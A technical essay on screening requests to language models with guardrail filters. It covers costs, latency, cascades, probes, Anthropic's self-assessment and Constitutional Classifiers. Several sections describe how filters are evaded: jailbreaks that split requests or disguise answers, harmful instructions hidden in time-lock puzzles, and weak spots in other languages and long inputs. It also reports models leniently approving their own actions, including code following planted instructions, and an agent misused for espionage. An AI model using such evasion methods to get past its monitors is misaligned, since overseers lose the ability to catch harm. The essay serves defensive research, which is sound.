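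At that rate, a million requests take 5.6 hours of accelerator time, which costs about \$17. But requests arrive at all hours, so the customer has to rent the accelerator for the whole month. That costs \$2,190, and the accelerator is idle more than 99% of the time. A spare in case of failure would double the cost.

| How the customer screens a million requests in a month | Cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | \$8,200 |
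| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | \$5,850 |
| Truncated model, accelerator rented all month | \$2,190 |
| Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's hosted filter | \$1,650 |
| Jev, a hosted decision model | \$53 |
| Truncated model, if the customer could pay for busy time only | \$17 |

The truncated model costs about a quarter as much as the Claude judge, although its computation alone would be nearly 500 times cheaper. A small model can also run on a much cheaper card. If one card at \$0.50 an hour was fast enough, the rent would be \$365 a month. These figures exclude the time engineers spend labeling examples and maintaining the filter.

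TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a decision model, in September 2026. Jev reads text but returns only numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). TypeSafe charges \$0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. A customer would need to screen about 42 million requests a month before the \$3-an-hour accelerator became cheaper than Jev. At low volume, the reasons to self-host a truncated model are therefore privacy, control or accuracy on the customer's own policy, unless the customer already has spare hardware.

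Hosted services can be this cheap partly because many customers share the hardware. Galileo prices its Luna-2 guard at \$0.01 per thousand checks, or \$10 per million, which is close to the truncated model's cost when only busy time is counted. According to *Luna-2*, the service processes more than 100 billion tokens a month, enough for about 80 million checks of this length.

The customer could also use a cascade. If the truncated model escalated 5% of requests to the Claude judge, the judge would cost \$410 a month. The monthly total would be \$2,600 with the accelerator or \$775 with the small card, compared with \$8,200 for sending every request to the judge.

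Blocking a prompt before it reaches the protected model also saves the price of the answer. At an assumed \$0.02 per answer, the cascade in the previous section, which blocked about 585 of a million requests, would save about \$12. That overstates the benefit, because about 500 of those requests were harmless and should have been answered. The saving matters more for a narrow service. If the household-advice app turned away 5% of a million requests as off-topic, it would save \$1,000. The \$2,190 accelerator would pay for itself if the filter correctly stopped 11% of them. These savings apply only to requests the customer blocks before sending, since the provider's billing rules cover anything the provider blocks.

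### Delay before the first word

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calculates the total time by adding the time taken by the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, plus network time for each filter that runs as an outside service. This sum is the worst case, because some of these steps can run at the same time.

Suppose the protected model takes 600 milliseconds to produce its first word and the prompt filter takes 25. The user sees the first word after 625 milliseconds if the service waits for the filter before calling the model, but after 600 if it starts both together and holds the answer until the filter finishes. Run in parallel, even a 300-millisecond filter adds no delay, but the service will have started paying for an answer to any prompt the filter blocks. An agent must also hold back its tool calls until the filter finishes, because deleting the answer wouldn't undo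 a call that made a payment.

Small filters add little delay. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its encoders take 8 to 15 milliseconds per input on an H100, compared with more than 57 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) puts the limit for real-time systems at 100 milliseconds, and those encoders are well within it.

A probe leaves a provider with even less delay to hide. Cunningham and colleagues thought only the suffix probe and the retrained last layer might add delay when checking prompts, because both require the protected model to process an added question. A small separate classifier reads a slightly longer text than the protected model does, but it can run in parallel and finish first.

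Checking an answer is harder to hide, because the filter needs text that doesn't exist yet. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for three ways to do it. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the answer, $v$ the number the model writes per second, $M$ the number of sentences and $D$ the time for one check. The time to complete the answer is then

$$T_{\text{end}}=\frac{N}{v}+D,\qquad T_{\text{pause}}=\frac{N}{v}+MD,\qquad T_{\text{alongside}}=\frac{N}{v}+(M-1)\Delta+D$$

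In the first case, the service checks the whole answer at the end. In the second, the model pauses after every sentence for a check. In the third, the model keeps writing while the guard checks the previous sentence. If a check takes longer than writing a sentence, the extra wait is $\Delta=\max(0,\,D-N/(Mv))$.

SentGuard's average answer had 160 tokens in 16 sentence chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds. At an assumed writing speed of 50 tokens a second, the formulas give these times, counted from when the model starts writing:

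| When the service checks | User sees the first words after | Answer complete after |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| After each sentence, with the model paused | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| After each sentence, with the model still writing | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Checking the response only after it is finished is the worst choice for a chat service, because the user waits three seconds before seeing any text. Checking it as the model generates it takes no more time in total and lets the user see the first sentence almost immediately. The guard falls behind only if the model generates more than about 280 tokens a second.

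Some filters check every token instead. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports timings with and without such a check. On a 1,000-token prompt, the first token took 127 milliseconds with the check and 104 without it, and each later token took 21.0 milliseconds, up from 18.7. A 512-token answer therefore took 10.8 seconds rather than 9.6, about 12% longer. Users would probably not notice the slower start, but the operator has to pay for about 12% more hardware time.

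A separate guard can avoid this slowdown by scoring one token while the model writes the next. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the guards took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which was fast enough on average to keep up with an 8-billion-parameter model. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds to score a token in each of 64 answers at once. Its report divides this by 64 to get 0.37 milliseconds per token per answer and treats that as the relevant figure in deployment. That is the right figure for estimating compute, but each answer still has to wait 23.7 milliseconds for its score. The model in the ADTGuard test wrote a token every 18.7 milliseconds, so HaloGuard 2.0 would fall behind that model unless it scored several tokens of each answer at a time.

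### Requests that wait for the second stage

A second stage adds delay only to the requests it receives. Chen writes the time for a single request $x$ as

$$T(x)=T_{\text{first}}+\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the first stage decides}\\ T_{\text{transfer}}+T_{\text{second}} & \text{if it escalates}\end{cases}$$

The second stage of a cascade can be quite slow without delaying most requests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning and takes 0.664 seconds per prompt on an H100, compared with 0.067 seconds for a version that doesn't reason. If a cascade escalates 5% of requests to the reasoning guard, the average delay rises by only 33 milliseconds, and the other 95% of requests take no longer. Running the checks in parallel with the protected model reduces the delay for escalated requests too. If the first stage takes 25 milliseconds,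 both checks together take 689 milliseconds, which is only 89 milliseconds longer than a protected model that needs 600 milliseconds to produce its first word.

The operator still needs enough hardware for the second stage. One H100 running the reasoning guard processed 1.51 prompts a second, so at a 5% escalation rate it could support a service receiving about 30 requests a second. If an attack or a change in traffic doubled the escalation rate, requests would start to queue.

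The average delay of a cascade is a poor guide to what its users experience. *Gate AI* (2026) reports timings for Gate AI's own security filter. The median check took 53 milliseconds and 90% took no more than 60, but the 95th percentile was 571. The mean was 104 milliseconds, a time that few requests can have taken. These timings are consistent with about 9% of requests taking half a second longer than the rest, as would happen if those requests went to a slower check. Operators should record the delay of escalated requests separately, because it falls mostly on people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

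Extra checks don't always add a noticeable delay. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, the blogger zihaoliu tested NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. It made three model calls per request instead of one, which zihaoliu had expected to triple the median time. The median rose by 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

### How fast are cloud guardrails?

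Cloud companies sell ready-made filters that a customer calls over the network. Two sets of timings from 2026 cover the same three services:

| Service | Average in the DeepContext test | Median in GuardionAI's test | 90th percentile in GuardionAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 77 ms | 169 ms | 204 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 81 ms | 381 ms | 1,549 ms |
| Amazon's guardrails | 235 ms | 445 ms | 892 ms |

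Neither source is neutral, since *DeepContext* (2026) presents a rival detector, which averaged 19 milliseconds, and GuardionAI's leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, ranks the company's own product first. Both put the three services in the same order by typical speed, but their times differ by a factor of two to five. Network distance may explain some of this difference. *DeepContext* ran its tests from Google Colab, which probably helped Google's service. The paper also gives two very different times for IBM's Granite Guardian, 125 milliseconds in a table and 1,430 in the discussion, so its other timings warrant some caution.

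Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* comes closer to an outside test, although the company ran it in partnership with Nvidia, whose guard models were among those compared. It timed each model on 450 fixed prompts, sent one at a time, so the results leave out the delay from queues that form under load. Most of the models ran on Artificial Analysis' own servers, and the only hosted service was OpenAI's moderation API, so the test doesn't settle the disagreement about the three cloud services.

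Even a single guard's latency can vary widely with the serving set-up. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds with one set-up and 32.75 milliseconds with another, with the same weights. Published timings can help a customer draw up a shortlist, but the customer should time the candidates from its own servers, with its own prompt lengths and at its busiest hour.

### Decision models against conventional guardrails

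Jev's low price raises the question of whether a general decision model could replace a purpose-built guard. In October, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compared Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells guardrails as part of its OpenShift AI platform (Red Hat, *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*). Other sources give a rough idea of how decision models perform on each measure.

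Jev costs far less than a frontier judge. *What Is Jev?* (Karo, 2026) reports a measured cost of \$0.000126 for a request containing four questions, or \$126 per million such requests. That is more than the \$53 in the budget above because the requests were longer. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) gives a latency of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds, which is similar to the cloud guardrails and several times slower than a small encoder on the customer's own hardware.

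Accuracy is the main uncertainty. Botmonster Tech notes that TypeSafe has published no model card or public benchmark scores for Jev. Chen's tests of two other decision models suggest that such models can do badly when they haven't been trained on the policy they enforce. Given 238 honest questions about Chinese law and compliance, an untrained 322-million-parameter model flagged 85 as violations, and an untrained 8-billion-parameter model flagged 215. After training on examples from the same field, the smaller model flagged one and the larger none. Customers can't retrain Jev because TypeSafe hasn't released its weights. If Jev flagged harmless requests as often as the smaller untrained model did, it would send more than a third of them to the second stage, and the Claude judge in the budget above would cost about \$2,900 a month instead of \$410.

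## What a small filter misses that the large model understands

A filter small enough to run on every request usually understands less than the model it protects, so the main concern is harmful requests that the model understands and the filter does not. If both understand a harmful request, the filter can catch it, and if neither does, the model's answer is probably useless.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* shows how wide this gap could be in 2025. The commercial filters it tested recognised some familiar jailbreaks but understood meaning poorly, and sometimes missed almost all plainly worded harmful questions. Simply asking a general-purpose model whether a question was harmful worked much better. Sawtell and colleagues' 897-parameter classifier did beat GPT-4o, but they had trained it on examples from the datasets used in the test. A small filter can do very well on material like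 its training data, but a large model can also handle much that it wasn't trained to screen. A builder therefore needs to know which kinds of material fall outside the filter's training.

### Specialist knowledge

In finance, a haircut is the amount a lender subtracts from the value of an asset used as security, in case its price falls. A \$100 bond with a 15% haircut counts as \$85 of security for a loan. Someone who asks how to hide high haircuts in a valuation wants help misleading others about risk, but a filter that has learned only the everyday meaning of "haircut" has no basis for flagging the request.

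The example comes from *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of such cases. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them, and added harmless prompts on the same subjects. Specialists annotated the 2,275 test examples. The researchers' guard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers.

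Some of that lead comes from familiarity, because the team made the guard's training prompts the same way as the test prompts. Some may reflect policy rather than knowledge. One prompt labeled harmful is about arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit. Choi and colleagues note that this is not always illegal, so a guard could interpret the term correctly and still classify the prompt as harmless. Even so, WildGuard has 7 billion parameters, and a first-stage filter a tenth of that size is unlikely to have more financial knowledge. Gaps in that knowledge can also make a filter flag harmless specialist questions.

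Missing knowledge is easier to see on a harmless task. In Banking77, a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. Minko and colleagues tested their GLiNER Guard encoders on it without training them for the task. The 147-million-parameter encoder sorted 8% of the messages correctly, and a 145-million-parameter version sorted 1%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o sorted 78% correctly. A third version of the encoder, with 209 million parameters, reached 59%. It is only slightly larger than the other two but started from a model with broader training, so what a small model learned before its safety training seems to matter more here than its size.

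### Less common languages

Minko and colleagues also compared the 147-million-parameter encoder with YuFeng-XGuard, the 8-billion-parameter guard that served as their second stage. The gap was small on blunt requests and very large on multilingual text:

| Test | F1 of the 147M encoder | F1 of the 8B guard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, plainly harmful requests | 98.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
| Aegis 2.0, answers in English | 75.7 | 80.4 | 4.7 |
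| Aegis 2.0, prompts in English | 80.2 | 86.4 | 6.2 |
| PolyGuard, prompts in many languages | 66.2 | 85.8 | 19.6 |
| PolyGuard, answers in many languages | 48.5 | 79.2 | 30.7 |

Minko and colleagues name both answers and multilingual text as weak points. In their results, answers alone do not seem to be a problem, since in English the encoder trailed by less on answers than on prompts. It trailed by a large margin when the answers were in other languages. The English results somewhat overstate the encoder's performance, because its training data included the training portion of Aegis 2.0.

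A larger filter doesn't always solve the problem. On the multilingual prompts, the small encoder outscored ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters, score 47.2), Nvidia's NemotronGuard (8 billion, 57.5) and Llama 4 Guard (12 billion, 62.4). The encoder's underlying model was trained on text in more than 100 languages, but the safety datasets that Minko and colleagues name are in English and Russian. So a filter may be able to read a language without having learned to recognize harmful content in it. Labelled examples in the missing languages may help more than extra parameters, without making the filter more expensive to run.

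### Long documents and earlier messages

Suppose a tenant pastes a 10,000-token lease into a chat and asks for a summary. On the second page, the lease defines "abandoned goods" as anything left in a shared hallway. Thirty pages later, a clause allows the landlord to sell abandoned goods without notice. Each sentence looks ordinary on its own, and only a reader who connects them will see that the landlord could sell a pushchair left in the hallway.

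Small filters are poorly suited to making such connections. Minko and colleagues trained their encoders on at most 384 tokens, less than 4% of this lease. A builder can slide a window of that length over the whole document, but no window will contain both the definition and the clause. The moving-average and maximum probes described earlier solve the different problem of finding a short passage that is harmful by itself. A probe on the protected model has an advantage over a separate filter here because the hidden states it reads already contain information from the earlier pages.

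Minko and colleagues expect larger guards to keep an advantage on inputs that require reasoning over a long context. But they do not report scores by length, so the size of this gap is much less certain than that of the language gap.

The same difficulty arises in conversations, where the texts are shorter. "Would twice as much work faster?" could be about fertiliser for tomatoes or medicine for a toddler, and a filter can't determine which without reading the earlier messages. An exchange classifier partly solves this problem.

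A filter needs much more compute if it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each of 20 turns adds 500 tokens, a filter that reads only the new text processes 10,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads everything processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 105,000. The operator can avoid the rereading by storing the filter's intermediate results between turns, but this takes memory for every open conversation.

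### Harm across an agent's steps

An agent's actions can be harmful even when every message in the record is harmless, as when an agent pays an invoice that the user only asked it to review. Jiao and Anderson call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which a message states outright. Three guard models had output scores that were no better than chance at spotting unsafe tool use, but the same models picked out harmful content in matched pairs more than 70% of the time.

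Guards built for chat did worst on complete trajectories. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-4B had a macro-F1 of 38.4 and Llama Guard 3-8B had 52.2. On a balanced test, a guard that labeled every trajectory safe would score 33. AgentDoG-4B, built for agents, averaged 62.3, but its scores ranged from 92.7 on one benchmark to 43.3 on another.

The guards' hidden states did separate safe tool use from unsafe, so the problem is not simply that small models fail to understand these trajectories. Jiao and Anderson then compared the direction that marks unsafe tool use with the one that marks harmful content, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In two general-purpose models, the similarity stayed near 0 through most layers. As a check, they split the examples of each risk in half and compared the directions fitted to the two halves. That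 similarity reached 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other, so the directions for the two risks were stable but nearly unrelated to each other. A probe trained only on harmful messages therefore cannot be relied on to detect unsafe tool use.

Attackers already misuse models in this way. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. Zhang and colleagues write that the model carried out most of the operation on its own and that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns.

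### A proof that some prompt filters must fail

Better training data could narrow each of these gaps. But for some models, according to the theorem by Ball and colleagues, no prompt filter that is much faster than the model can close the gap entirely.

Their main theorem starts from any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, $G$. It states that there exist a language model $M'$ and a source of harmful prompts $G'$ such that every filter running significantly faster than $M'$ satisfies

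$$\Pr_{x\sim G'}[\text{filter flags }x]\;\approx\;\Pr_{x\sim G}[\text{filter flags }x]$$

The left side is the filter's recall on these harmful prompts, and the right side is its false positive rate on the innocent ones. A filter that flags 1% of the innocent prompts therefore catches only about 1% of the harmful ones. To catch 90%, it would have to flag 90% of the innocent prompts too.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation. The best-known kind asks for

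$$r^{\,2^t} \bmod n$$

which means squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The number $n$ is the product of two secret primes. With $r=2$, $t=10$ and $n=7\times 11=77$, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. They compute $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, find that $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the answer from $2^4=16$. With primes hundreds of digits long, the maker of the puzzle can still use this shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

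In the proof, a harmful prompt hides an instruction inside such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction, but the filter has too little time even to detect the puzzle.

Ball and colleagues proved related results for filters that may take more time, under other conditions:

| What the filter checks | Time the filter may take | Cryptographic assumption | Further condition |
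|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model | Time-lock puzzles | None |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | The model shares a secret key with malicious users |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | Public-key encryption | The model has a public key that malicious users can use |
| Answers, along with prompts | Any polynomial time, even more than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Neither model nor filter can directly test whether an answer is harmful |

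An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists use this as a generous definition of "efficient".

These theorems show that such models exist, but not that Claude, Gemini or GPT is one. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it could do a very long chain of squarings only by writing out many tokens or calling a tool. An output filter might well catch the instruction when it appeared. The main theorem also does not settle what a provider could achieve by reading hidden states.

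The missed haircut and the poor scores on multilingual answers have nothing to do with cryptography, and more training could reduce such errors. Ball and colleagues argue that artificial constructions are still relevant, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum in which someone stole more than \$60 million through a flaw that had seemed contrived. That example is a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will stop every attack, but it does not help an operator estimate how many will get through.

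The theorem holds only if its cryptographic assumptions hold. A faster algorithm for a hard problem does not necessarily break them. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and cryptographers compensate by using longer numbers. No one knows whether P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A practical proof that it does would break all the cryptography in the table. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle based on squaring. Ball and colleagues note that researchers have since built time-lock puzzles on a problem called learning with errors, which may also resist quantum computers.

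### Letting the large model judge its own conversation

When a small filter doesn't understand a conversation well enough to judge it, a provider can ask the protected model to assess it instead. In Anthropic's self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

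This takes little computation because the model keeps its intermediate results for every token it has processed in the KV cache. If a 27-billion-parameter model has had a 10,000-token conversation, and the instruction and assessment add 80 tokens, the assessment takes about 4.3 trillion operations, at two operations per parameter per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard would need about 80 trillion to read the conversation from the start, and the truncated Qwen model about 3.5 trillion. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the work of attending to the stored conversation, and because hardware is less efficient when a model writes tokens one at a time. Still, the large model can sometimes assess a conversation with less computation than a small guard needs to read it.

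On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of what a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority cases, with a 1% false positive rate. If that classifier flagged 100 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 78 of them and about 10,000 others. No team could read all of those closely, so the priority score matters.

Some of the 10,000 might be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

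Self-assessment has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If a small filter passed a conversation that the large model later flagged, and a person has confirmed the label, that conversation is a particularly useful training example because it is of a kind the filter misclassifies.

### A judge that may already be misled

The main objection to self-assessment is that a model that has just gone along with a harmful request may not recognise the harm when asked about it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. O'Shei argues that small moderation models lack the depth to follow the context but are at least isolated from whatever persuaded the large model to cooperate.

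*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in ten models. The models rated actions, such as code changes, both when the user presented them in a new conversation and when the model appeared to have just taken the action itself and was asked about it in a follow-up. They tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own.

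In the code test, the researchers could check the ratings by running the code. When models rated their own code in a fresh conversation, a correct solution outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating was requested as a follow-up, and to 89% when the model wrote the code and the rating in a single response. The bias was strongest for bad code, where an accurate rating matters most. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

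The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a fresh conversation had little effect. The bias was also much weaker, or absent, when the action really came from another model or a person. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples can therefore overestimate how well it will work on the model's own actions.

Anthropic puts its self-assessment question to Claude in the position where Khullar and colleagues found this bias. It should help that much of the question concerns the user's request rather than the quality of Claude's own work. Claude also assesses conversations it has just had, so the agreement figures for Fable 5 should already include any leniency of this kind. Khullar and colleagues tested older models, the newest from 2025, so the bias may not be equally large in Fable 5.

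*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that leading models in 2025 often answered requests that they correctly identified as harmful when asked. The rate was as high as 30% for Claude 3.7 and above 50% for Mistral Large. In such cases the model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse, so a follow-up question has a good chance of exposing the failure. A follow-up question is much less likely to work when a false story has convinced the model that the request is legitimate.

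A provider can remove much of the bias by copying the conversation into a fresh context and asking the model to judge it as someone else's. The model must then reread the whole conversation, which in the example above means processing 10,000 tokens instead of 80, or about 125 times the computation. Because this would be expensive for every conversation, a provider could limit it to a random sample and the conversations whose first assessment was borderline.

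Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer, and O’Shei expects companies to keep independent controls alongside it. The benefit depends on how often both layers miss the same conversations. If a small filter misses 10% of harmful conversations and self-assessment misses 22%, between 0 and 10% will get past both, or 2.2% if the misses are independent. The real figure is probably higher than 2.2%, because conversations that mislead the large model with specialist or many-step deception are likely to get past the small filter too. Self-assessment comes too late to block the response it follows, but in a long agent session it could still stop the next action.

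### When only the protected model is upgraded

A customer can switch to a newer protected model and keep the same text filter. This is convenient, but it can make the combined system less safe even though the filter performs as before.

To see how, divide harmful requests into kinds, such as short requests in English or requests in a language that the filter handles badly. Let $n_k$ be the number of requests of kind $k$, $r_k$ the filter's recall on them, and $a_k$ the share of the missed requests that the protected model understands and answers. The number of harmful answers is

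$$H=\sum_k n_k\,(1-r_k)\,a_k$$

An upgrade of the protected model leaves $r_k$ alone and changes $a_k$. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, and the old model could barely follow the second language while the new one is fluent in it:

| | Short requests in English | Requests in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 |
| Requests the filter misses | 45 | 60 |
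| Of these, requests the old model answers | 9 | 6 |
| Of these, requests the new model answers | 9 | 30 |

Harmful answers rise from 15 to 39. The filter's overall recall is 89.5% with both the old and new models, so a test of the filter alone would show no change. The filter was already weak in this language, but the old model understood the language too poorly to give as many harmful answers. The same can happen when a new model gets better at handling longer inputs, specialist subjects or tool use, as new models tend to. Its harmful answers may also be more useful to someone who means harm.

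The example assumes that the new model is no better at refusing. If its safety training has improved as much as its understanding, $a_k$ may fall instead, and the upgrade would make the service safer. An operator can find out which happens only by testing the filter and the new model together and measuring each kind of request separately.

Methods that use the protected model's own understanding are less vulnerable to this problem. Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to improve with each new model, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. A probe needs retraining after an upgrade, but it can then use the new model's better understanding of the text.

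A customer with only a text filter can still limit the harm from its mistakes by deciding in advance which inputs it is fit to classify. Minko and colleagues suggest escalating structurally difficult inputs as well as uncertain ones. The service could send every request to the second stage if it is longer than the filter's training texts, in a language on which nobody has tested the filter, or part of an agent's run of tool calls. These requests would be escalated even when the filter is confidently wrong, because the rule doesn't depend on the filter's score. The second stage must be able to handle those inputs, and the customer has to pay for the extra checks. If 6% of requests are too long and another 4% are in untested languages, the rule could raise the escalation rate by as much as 10 percentage points. The household-advice app could avoid most of that cost by capping the length of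 a question, since few household questions need 10,000 tokens.

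## Two-stage screening at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run the models they protect, so their filters can use the models' hidden states as well as text. All three have deployed classifiers that run on these states, and each has described a cascade in which a language model rechecks what the first stage passes on. Their first stages differ mainly in what they detect.

### Anthropic's four systems

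Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what the protected model may help with. One rule allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. The first generation stopped most of the jailbreaks it faced, but Anthropic reports that it raised compute costs by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

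In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | What it consists of | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
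| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe, then the probe combined with a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the best-supported result. Anthropic says the production system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the table, where the first generation adds 23.7% to compute and the production system needs 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%.

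Most of the 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%, came before the exchange classifier or the probe. The "last generation" system in the table, which is the team's own rebuilt version of the older design, already refused only 0.073% of traffic. The production system refused about 140 more requests per million than the two-stage cascade. The team measured the systems at different times, so changes in traffic may explain part of that difference.

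The vulnerability rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. If the production system were as easy to break as the exchange classifier, testers making 198,000 attempts would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The counts suggest that Anthropic reduced the compute needed for screening without making the system easier to break, but they are too small to show that it became harder to break.

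### Why it helps to judge an answer with its prompt

Attackers had beaten the older design in two ways. Some split a request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive words with innocent ones.

An exchange classifier can use the prompt to work out what the stand-ins mean. It can also catch split requests, because the pieces often come together once the model starts to respond. By then, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the text often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. Testers found four attacks on the older system that worked on all eight forbidden questions, and reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

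Access to the prompt may explain only part of the improvement. The exchange system also checked answers with a model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, which was larger and more capable than the older system's output classifier. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the team expects this to matter little because a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team kept running its standard input classifier past the prompt and into the answer. Another provider could try this without collecting new data.

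Disguises also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

### Why Anthropic replaced the small first-stage model

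To reduce the exchange classifier's compute, the team trained a new version from Claude Haiku 4.5 and built a cascade by putting a model about a third of that size in front of it. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The newer Haiku classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade for a factor of about two. The small model used 77% of the remaining compute, so the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe.

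### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A probe that monitors an answer as it streams must give a score after each token, but its training labels describe complete exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same ordinary chemistry question, and only one later turns harmful. If every token counts equally in training, the shared opening is labeled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. The probe then learns to give that opening a 50% chance of harm, so in use it would treat ordinary chemistry questions as suspicious.

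Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first smooth the scores. If $z_t=w^\top h_t+b$ is the probe's raw score for token $t$, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, the smoothed score is the average over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Smoothing averages the scores of $M = 16$ tokens. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% chance of harm. Without smoothing, the token that scored +10 would look almost certainly harmful.

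They then weight the loss, the quantity that training minimises, towards the places where the probe sees the most harm:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=M}^{T} a_t\,\ell\bigl(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the exchange, $y$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor positions with higher scores. The team set it to 1, which gives a position with a smoothed score of 3 about 1,100 times the weight of one at −4.

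In the conversation that turns harmful, the opening gets almost no weight, so the probe can rate it as harmless with little penalty. In the harmless conversation, a confident false alarm at any point takes most of the weight and raises the loss sharply. This penalty suits a streaming filter, where a single flag can end the answer.

Each change helped on its own, and combining them worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. In deployment, the probe uses a moving average like the one in Anthropic's 2025 re-use study, because it only has to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

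Using more than about a quarter of the team's training exchanges did not improve the probe. The team used scores from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 as labels, though ordinary harmful-or-harmless labels worked about as well.

The number of layers the probe read mattered more. It let about 1.4% of attacks through when it read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and did worse with fewer layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt also got their best results from using all the layers.

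### Combining the probe with a classifier

The team compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data. It set every classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe missed fewer attacks than the small model from the cascade and almost matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which could annoy many users if the probe's result were final.

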